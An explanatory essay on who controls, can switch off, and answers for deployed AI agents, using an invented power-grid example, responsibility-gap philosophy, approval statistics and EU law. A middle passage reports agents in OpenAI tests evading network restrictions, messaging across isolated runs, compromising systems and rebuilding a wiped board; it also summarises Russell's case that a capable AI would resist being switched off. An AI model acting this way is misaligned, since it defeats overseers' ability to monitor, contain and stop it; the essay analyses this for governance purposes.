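# Who controls an AI system, and can it still be switched off once others depend on it?

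## What does it mean to control an AI system, and to switch it off?

Control of an AI system is the ability of people to direct what it does and to stop it when it does something they do not want. When one person buys, installs and runs a program on one computer, it is easy to see who has that ability. It is harder with many commercial AI systems, where one company trains the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third builds a product around it, and a fourth relies on that product for its daily work. Several of them may be able to halt the system, but possibly none can do so without causing damage. Control is harder still with AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision at each step. An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer mostly does harm once somebody acts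 on it.

In an invented example, an electricity network company runs one region's lines and substations and uses an AI agent to plan maintenance. The agent reads sensor data, picks the lines to take out of service, books repair crews and reroutes power around them. It sends small switching instructions straight to the substations, while an engineer in the control room approves the large ones. The company bought the agent from an integrator, a software firm that connected a general-purpose language model to the company's scheduling and switching systems. A developer owns the model, trained it and serves it over the internet from a cloud host's data centres.

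### The parties behind a deployed system

Researchers call this kind of arrangement an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adopts a 2023 definition in which "several actors contribute towards the production, deployment, use, and functionality" of the technology. The cloud host supplies computing power, storage and networking; *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples. The developer supplies the trained model, and the integrator turns the model into a product. The network company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use in its own operations. It is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The control-room engineers are the users. The regulator is the public body that licenses the network company and can penalise it for blackouts. One firm may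 fill several of these roles, as when a developer owns its data centres and sells finished agents directly.

A regulated firm at the far end of this chain has to manage the risks of the whole system, yet it may not know what they are. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons for this. Suppliers tend not to share what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks also come from the combination of parts and appear only once the system is in use. For example, the developer might update its model while the integrator leaves its own instructions to the agent unchanged. Each choice may be harmless alone, but together they could lead the agent to misread a fault code from a transformer, an error that neither supplier foresaw.

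According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a few companies at the top of the chain may also gain enough market power to take unilateral actions that affect everyone below them. If a developer retires a model, the network company loses it too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, drawing on earlier interviews with engineers, reports that each party tends to take responsibility only for the component it directly controls. This contributes to what philosophers call the responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody seems to be the right person to answer for it.

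### Authority, effective control and accountability

People use "being in control" to mean several things, and often switch between them when arguing about AI. Authority is the recognised right to direct or stop a system, granted by a contract, licence or statute. Effective control is the practical ability to direct or stop the system in time, without more loss or disruption than one is willing to accept. Accountability is the duty to explain what the system did and to bear the consequences.

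Both qualifications in the definition of effective control matter. An engineer who can halt the agent only ten minutes after it has overloaded a line does not have effective control of that line. A company also lacks effective control if halting the agent tonight would cut power to a district and the company will not do that.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) combines all of this into one demanding definition of control. Identifiable people and institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to. The paper separates technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system) from institutional control (whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to). Institutional control is impossible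 without technical control, and technical control protects little if nobody is in a position to use it. The definition seems right as an ideal, but separate terms are better for describing actual arrangements, which often include some of these elements without the others.

For part of 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the authority to stop its own AI agents but lacked effective control over them. Between May and July, agents in its internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so for weeks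 the company did not know it had a reason to use its authority. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. People eventually stopped the incident, so the loss of control was temporary.

A party can also hold authority without bearing the consequences. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, sees this danger in giving the developer the final say over an agent's actions. The developer may be the best judge of whether a model is dangerous in general, but it does not always know the local regulations, contracts or approval chain behind a particular action, and the deployer answers for the result. Wang therefore proposes that developers keep a strong say over whether to release a dangerous model, while deployers make the final decision on concrete actions. In the example, the developer would decide whether the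 model is fit to sell, and the network company would decide whether a given line goes out of service on Tuesday. The proposal is attractive, but it assumes that the deployer knows enough about the system to decide well, and a deployer at the end of a long supply chain may not.

A network company can be accountable for an AI system without having effective control of it. For example, the regulator might fine the company for a blackout caused by a model update that nobody had told it about. Some institutions have rules that make people accountable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and forbids anyone to transfer accountability to a technology. This stops people from using the machine as an excuse, but it does not by itself give the officer a better view of the system or a faster way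 to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a record of who decided what provides only answerability, which means that someone explains the decision. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

Effective control without authority is the least familiar combination, and agents have made it easy to gain. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent acted on a request from someone who was not its owner, which left it unclear whether that person was at fault or the owner, who had not configured access controls. Similarly, a repair contractor who emails the network company's agent and gets an outage date changed would have briefly directed the system without any right to do so or duty to explain.

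People often call such cases "loss of control", a phrase with no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues instead rate events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviations" cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain, as when an agent misroutes power for an hour. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great expense. A regional blackout that engineers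 struggle for days to end might count as bounded. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

Handing work to an agent does not in itself mean losing control of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about one of the three extreme outcomes they consider, a permanent loss of human influence over the course of civilisation. They write that delegation alone does not establish such a loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The network company could use the same three items as a checklist. The ability to replace the agent is the easiest of these to lose unnoticed, because nothing in the daily running of the network tests it.

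### Wiener's warning and the plug

The idea that people might be able to switch a machine off and still fail to do so in time goes back at least to May 1960, when *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) wrote that the slowness of human action may nullify our "effective control" of machines, since a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver reacts. He also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his nerves no longer carry signals about the position of his limbs. An operator may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to decide when to use it, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn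 it off". This can happen even when the machine is not especially fast. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

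Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, and any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. A blunter reply, that one can always pull the plug, became more popular. Wiener had heard it "again and again" by the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, where he replied that turning a machine off effectively requires knowing whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee this knowledge. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell still judged the plug reply perhaps the most common response among AI researchers to worries about superhuman AI. His *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues that a superintelligent machine would foresee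 the switch and take steps against it, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. Russell's argument concerns machines far more capable than Wiener's, whereas Wiener's objection applies even to the bottle factory, which does not resist being switched off.

### What "switching off" can mean

An AI system also may not have a single off switch. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes, depending on what had gone wrong, rather than flip a physical switch.

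It is also unclear what "it" refers to in "switch it off". *How to Count AIs* (2026) illustrates the problem with Claude, Anthropic's model. The name could mean the base model or any version adapted for a particular use. A single system may span millions of running instances, start other agents, and share its weights with other deployments. (The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model.) An order to switch off an AI system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what to stop. In the network company's case, such an order could mean any of the following.

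| Act | What it stops | Who can do it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One run of the agent, such as tonight's rerouting plan | The engineer in the control room | Every other run, and any instruction the agent has already sent |
| Revoking access | The agent's use of the substations or scheduling system, or the company's use of the model | The network company for its own systems; the developer for the model | The model, for other customers |
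| Stopping the service | The hosted model, for every customer at once | The developer or the cloud host | The stored weights, from which the developer can restart the service |
| Deleting the weights | The model itself, if no other copy exists | The developer | Any copy in other hands |
| Withdrawing the system | The company's use of the agent, for good or for a long period | The network company | The maintenance work, which someone else must now do |

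The acts differ in whom they affect. Revoking the agent's access to the substations stops it from opening or closing anything, but it can still draw up plans. Stopping the service affects every customer. If the developer finds a dangerous fault and shuts the model down, the network company immediately loses its maintenance planner, even though it had no part in the decision. The acts also differ in how reversible they are. An engineer can start a new session within minutes, but once the last copy of the weights is gone, the developer would have to train a model again.

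None of these acts undoes what the agent has already done. A line it took out of service stays out, and a crew it sent to a pylon is still there. Whether a halt is safe therefore depends on the condition it leaves behind. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which the halted system leaves people and equipment unharmed. The steps needed to reach one may depend on the level at which someone stops the system.

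Withdrawal is different because the agent's work still has to be done. The company must find planners, simpler software or another supplier, and it bears the loss until the substitute works. The company depends on the agent when no adequate substitute is ready and the loss would be serious. Its right to stop the agent is then less useful to it than the contract suggests.

Suppose the region loses power and the agent contributed to the outage. Can anyone establish who was directing the agent and who must answer for what it did? Could its makers have designed the system so that this was clear from the start? Suppose also that the company decides to get rid of the agent, and that it has an undisputed right to do so and a working switch. Why might it still find the consequences of switching the agent off unacceptable?

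## Why can it be unclear who is responsible for what an AI system does?

Suppose the maintenance agent in the electricity example sends a substation a switching instruction too small to need an engineer's approval, and the instruction overloads a line and blacks out a district. Each party then has a reasonable excuse. The engineer on shift never saw the instruction. The network company used the agent as the integrator's manual told it to. The integrator had tested its product against every fault it could think of, and the developer had trained a general-purpose model without knowing anything about this company's substations. All of these excuses may be true. Philosophers disagree about whether nobody would then be responsible or whether it would only be hard to work out who is. Better records and contracts can help to identify the responsible person only in the second case.

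### The argument for a responsibility gap

The dispute is about moral responsibility, which takes more than causing something. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she only caused the deaths, but if she dropped the tube on purpose, it is also fitting to blame and punish her.

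The best-known argument that AI can leave nobody responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so it transfers control of the machine, and responsibility for it, from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle, because everyone knows how candles behave. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer.

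A machine that learns on the job upsets this arrangement, because its maker can no longer list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at the optimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Put generally, the argument runs:

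1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between courses of action.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control, because the machine changes its own rules during operation and nobody can read off from a neural network what it has learned.
3. The operators often lack it too, because the machine has better information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow.
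4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore machines sometimes cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias hardly discusses whether the machine itself could be responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, explicitly assumes that such a machine can decide and act but is not a moral agent. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made an argument similar to Matthias's about autonomous weapons, asking who, from the designers to the commanding officer, could answer for a robot's war crime. Matthias does not think society could escape the problem by giving the machines up, because tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs.

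The argument only partly fits a modern language model. A hosted model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the network company's agent, unlike the lift system, does not rewrite itself as it works. But its developer still cannot tell from the weights what the agent will do with an unfamiliar fault code, and that is probably enough reason to raise the argument.

### Who denies the gap, and on what grounds

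Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that the people who deploy a machine have it. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. Suppose she orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She did not control that bombing, since the same order could easily have led the drone to other targets or to none. But she did control whether anyone in the region faced the risk of a bombing. Himmelreich compares her with a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer cannot choose which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The commander meant no harm and may not deserve blame, but she must answer for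 taking the risk.

In a footnote, Himmelreich limits this claim to commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, where only deploying it risked harm. This limit matters for systems that people have come to depend on. The manager who first bought the maintenance agent had such a choice, but her successor may not if the planners have left and running the network without the agent would also risk a blackout.

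*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that responsibility does not require control. For example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he may still deserve blame because he knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car. It concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. This concession matters little for the passenger in a self-driving car, because everyone knows roughly what kinds of accident a car can have. A general-purpose agent connected to email, payments and switching equipment can go wrong in many more ways, so the argument is weaker for such agents.

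Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the argument's assumption that our ways of holding someone responsible are too rigid for the new machines. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities, which also casts doubt on the premise that the machine stands outside it. He may be right that the practice will adapt, but that does not yet help the people who lost power work out whom to approach. Until the practice adapts, they are in much the same position as if there were a gap.

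Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but worry less about them. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) even welcomes some gaps, because they let people delegate certain tragic choices to a machine instead of carrying the responsibility themselves. One such choice might be which district loses power in a shortage. The Cambridge chapter adds that preventing a repeat doesn't always require blame, since a programmer can fix the fault even when there is nobody to punish. This still requires somebody to have the duty to fix it, and in a long supply chain it may be unclear who that is.

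The critics seem to have shown that the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias supposed. People who knowingly put a fallible system in charge of something dangerous must answer for the failures they could have expected. The remaining gap covers harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and perhaps harms from systems that nobody could refuse any longer.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

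*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates unclear responsibility with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge on March 6, 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to decide what each was responsible for and to what extent. An investigator who knew everything could have worked that out, but would find nobody to blame in a true responsibility gap.

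Most failures in an AI supply chain probably look more like the ferry. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and claims that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. In one of his examples, Carol's software speeds a car up whenever the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, these choices cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. For Kiener, people are morally answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Carol and Dan are therefore both answerable, and involving engineers, testers and regulators would not make either of them less so, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people.

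Kiener fills the responsibility gap by asking less of the people involved. Sometimes they can answer adequately just by saying that they did their best and failed for reasons beyond their control. Victims are entitled to hear this, and it matters a good deal to them, but accountability also includes bearing the consequences. Even if twenty people each owe the blacked-out district an explanation, the district may still get no compensation.

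AI agents add more participants, and it can be hard to tell even how many there are. *How to Count AIs*, the paper on identifying AI systems from the previous section, opens with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a crowd-sourced network-mapping service and agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Each vendor's agent reports that it stayed within his instructions, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. *How to Count AIs* leaves open whether the man or any of the developers should be liable, and the first obstacle to deciding is finding out which agent did what.

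Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, accordingly treat each point at which one agent delegates to another as a potential accountability gap, since organisations rarely assign responsibility for it explicitly. The number of organisations involved also matters. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first setting, the organisation can change any of the agents. In the other two, a failure between agents can fall outside any single organisation's controls. The network company could change its own agent, for example, but not a contractor's booking agent that kept accepting impossible dates. Agent identifiers and logs would help to sort out such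 cases, but they would not provide the missing control.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, blame may fall disproportionately on the person nearest the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

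One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009. The plane was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot, and the captain had gone to rest, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable instruments and a series of alarms. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the system to accept as valid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all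 228 people on board.

Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, which were real, but Elish points to the conditions behind them. Years of flying with reliable automation had given pilots little practice at flying by hand, and the automation disengaged when they needed that practice most.

Responsibility can be unclear even when the operator is plainly at fault. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own computer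 was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two people to one. The remaining safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had more control than the phrase "crumple zone" suggests, since she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But the job Uber designed, watching a car drive itself for hours, made inattention likely. The case fits Elish's pattern in that the criminal penalties fell on the operator and not the company, but it does not show that she was a mere scapegoat.

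If a network company makes a control-room engineer approve two hundred switching plans in a shift and one of them causes a blackout, her name is on the approval. An inquiry that stops there will miss whoever decided that one person could check two hundred plans.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain what human control of autonomous weapons and other systems requires beyond putting a person near the controls. Many people in the debate about weapons were already calling for "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. The paper bases its theory on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will that says people control their actions if those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. It derives two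 necessary conditions for meaningful human control and frames them as requirements for designers.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

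Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Suppose the network company cares about keeping power on for patients who use ventilators at home. The agent meets the tracking condition if it changes its plan when such a patient moves into a home supplied by a line it was about to take out of service. If it only minimises crew hours, it fails the condition, even if an engineer is monitoring it. The condition is harder to apply when the relevant people disagree. The company may want cheaper maintenance while the regulator wants fewer interruptions, and an agent that tracks one set of reasons will to some extent fail to track the other.

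Tracing may be the harder condition for the company to meet. The control-room engineer accepts responsibility but may not know how the model behaves with unusual inputs. The developer's researchers know more about the model but have never seen the network, and they do not expect people in the blacked-out district to blame them. The integrator's staff fall in between. Together, these people may have all the understanding and acceptance of responsibility that tracing requires without any one of them having both. The company could fix this by appointing a head of automated switching, training her on the agent's known failures, requiring the suppliers to warn her of updates, and letting her refuse them.

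Himmelreich notes that the two-condition theory sets a high bar for the machine, which must respond to moral reasons, while his own sets a high bar for the commander, whose order must reliably make the difference to the outcome. The network company can satisfy his account more easily, because it needs only a manager who really decides whether the agent runs. The two-condition theory is more useful to somebody designing the agent.

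Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2023). First, the system should have an explicit domain of morally acceptable operation and stay inside it. For the agent, this might mean never switching a line that feeds a hospital. Second, people and AI should have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities, so that the engineer knows when the agent is working from stale sensor data. Third, people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, which is not the case for the engineer with two hundred plans to check. Fourth, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. These properties are still some way from a pass-or-fail test, but an auditor could collect evidence about each of them.

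### Does human approval secure control?

Many organisations and lawmakers rely on a person to review what the system proposes. Matthias illustrates a problem with this using a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He points out that requiring a pathologist to check every result would defeat the program's purpose.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compares them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. It concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations or override good ones, and do not reliably tell the two apart. The policies can also do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable to use and shift the blame for the algorithms'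 errors onto the overseers. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Evidence from AI agents suggests something similar, though less decisively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks before taking many actions. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something looks wrong.

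That reading is plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit. It would be less reassuring in a control room, where an operator who steps in after the agent has opened a switch may be too late.

When the agent does ask, people nearly always agree. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, so the figure does not show that users approve without looking. Judging whether approval secures control would require knowing the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, which neither of these figures measures. But a person who says yes more than nine times in ten has little reason to read the next request closely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) had already raised this worry about "approval fatigue". It reported that confining the agent to a restricted set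 of files and network connections had cut requests by 84 per cent in internal use. When there are fewer requests, people are more likely to read each one properly. The network company could do the same by letting the agent switch only lines whose loss would not interrupt supply. The engineer would then receive a handful of difficult cases instead of two hundred routine ones.

### How the law assigns responsibility

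Legislators can assign duties by statute before anything goes wrong, even if philosophers still disagree. The European Union's AI Act gives most of the duties for "high-risk" systems to the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, here the network company, has the others. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A maintenance agent that only books repair crews probably falls outside this category, but one that prevents overloads by operating switches could fall within it.

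Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. If the agent is high-risk, the network company must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the agent's use. Suspension is practical only if the company can manage without the agent.

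Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the network company had bought the agent to draft crew schedules, and its engineers later connected it to the substations to prevent overloads. The company might then take on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation, for a system whose core it did not build. The original provider must normally cooperate and share the necessary information, but it need not hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that excludes such uses in its terms could therefore leave its customer with a provider's duties but without the knowledge to fulfil them.

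These rules do not yet bind high-risk systems. The main requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026, the date Kurtz and Krawiecka gave in April 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the Act's own list, including electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

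In the meantime, ordinary law applies, and it has already been used to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot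 accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was simple, involving one company, one website and a customer who had kept a screenshot. The tribunal did not have to decide how to divide a loss between an airline and its chatbot's supplier. By the same reasoning, the network company could not blame the agent for the blackout, but could still try to recover its losses from the integrator or the developer.

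## Can an AI agent's actions be traced to the people who control it?

Jake Moffatt could bring his claim against Air Canada because he knew whose chatbot had misled him. People affected by an AI agent often don't know whose it is. Suppose an agent queries a neighbouring network company's booking system thousands of times an hour, until repair crews start turning up in the wrong places. The company's engineers can see the requests and the internet addresses they came from, but not whose agent sent them or which model it runs on.

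Attribution means establishing which agent did something and on whose behalf. An agent's owner can give it proof of who sent it in advance, or investigators can trace the damage back to the owner afterward. Proof given in advance is quicker and more reliable, but only owners willing to identify themselves will provide it.

### Binding, certificates and identifiers

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe three systems that would make agents attributable. One of them, identity binding, links an agent or one of its actions to a legally recognised person or company, once someone has checked that the person or company is genuine. Banks already check their customers in this way. In 2025 nothing comparable existed for agents dealing with other agents, or for parties other than the user, such as insurers, who take on some of the responsibility.

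The identity of the person responsible for an agent does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for good cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Strangers would learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

Certification attaches claims to an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval and how it treats sensitive data. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Agents are probably harder to certify than privacy policies, because nobody can yet guarantee how a general-purpose system will behave, and a claim about its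 behaviour may go out of date as it runs.

An agent identifier is a unique number for one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. Others can use the number to look up the agent's certificates and, where the rules allow, its owner. Existing substitutes, such as login tokens and internet addresses, provide less information. A login token works at a single service, so it cannot show that the same agent caused trouble on five websites, or that another agent created it as a helper. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

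Identifiers for AI agents are of little use until others recognise them. A company that buys a tool for reviewing its agent's actions benefits immediately, but one that assigns its agents identifiers gains very little if websites and contractors ignore them. This may slow the adoption of identifiers even among companies that have nothing to hide.

### A credential, field by field

A signed credential can combine all of this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard arrangement with three parties. An issuer makes claims and signs them, a holder keeps the signed credential, and a verifier checks it before granting access. In the electricity example, the network company issues the credential, the maintenance agent holds it, and a gateway computer in front of each substation verifies it.

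The signature is a number that the company computes from the credential's contents with a secret key. The gateway uses a matching public key to confirm that the company signed the contents and that nobody has altered them since, but it cannot confirm that they are true.

An agent's credential also has to record who authorised the agent, for what, and until when. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding these delegation records to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons, so that websites would not need a new login system for agents. The network company's credential might look like this.

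| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The network company | Tells the gateway which public key to use |
| Agent | Maintenance agent, instance 4471 | Separates this copy from all the others |
| Software | The integrator's product and the developer's model, with version numbers | Exposes an update that nobody approved |
| Principal | The network company; contact: its head of automated switching | Gives investigators a company and a person |
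| Permitted actions | Switch the lines on an attached list; book crews for up to 20,000 dollars | Sets the scope of the agent's authority |
| Exclusions | Any line that feeds a hospital | Overrides the list if somebody makes a mistake in it |
| Validity | Tuesday, 06:00 to 18:00 | Ends the authority without anyone having to act |
| Handing on | One further agent, for crew bookings only | Limits the length of the chain |
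| Cancellation | Address of the company's list of cancelled credentials | Lets the gateway check that the credential still holds |
| Signature | The number computed from all the entries above | Exposes forgery and alteration |

The software entry guards against an operator who registers an agent, lets it earn a good reputation and then secretly swaps its model for a malicious one. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes whenever the model does, and checking whether the agent behaves as its record suggests it should. The network company could not compute the fingerprint itself, because the developer keeps the weights, so it would have to trust the version number that the developer reports. Comparing behaviour requires no access to the weights, but a maintenance agent's behaviour also changes when its work does, for example in the first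 week of winter storms.

Naming a person in an AI agent's credential does not by itself meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because that person must also understand the agent. If they don't, the company has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for the agent's actions.

The permitted actions are probably the hardest entry to write. South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into settings that a computer can enforce and an auditor can inspect. A spending limit is easy to translate, but "switch only lines whose loss would not interrupt supply" is harder, because whether a line is spare depends on demand and on which other lines are already out. To enforce that rule, the gateway would need a live model of the whole network. A fixed list of permitted lines is much simpler, but it will sometimes be wrong.

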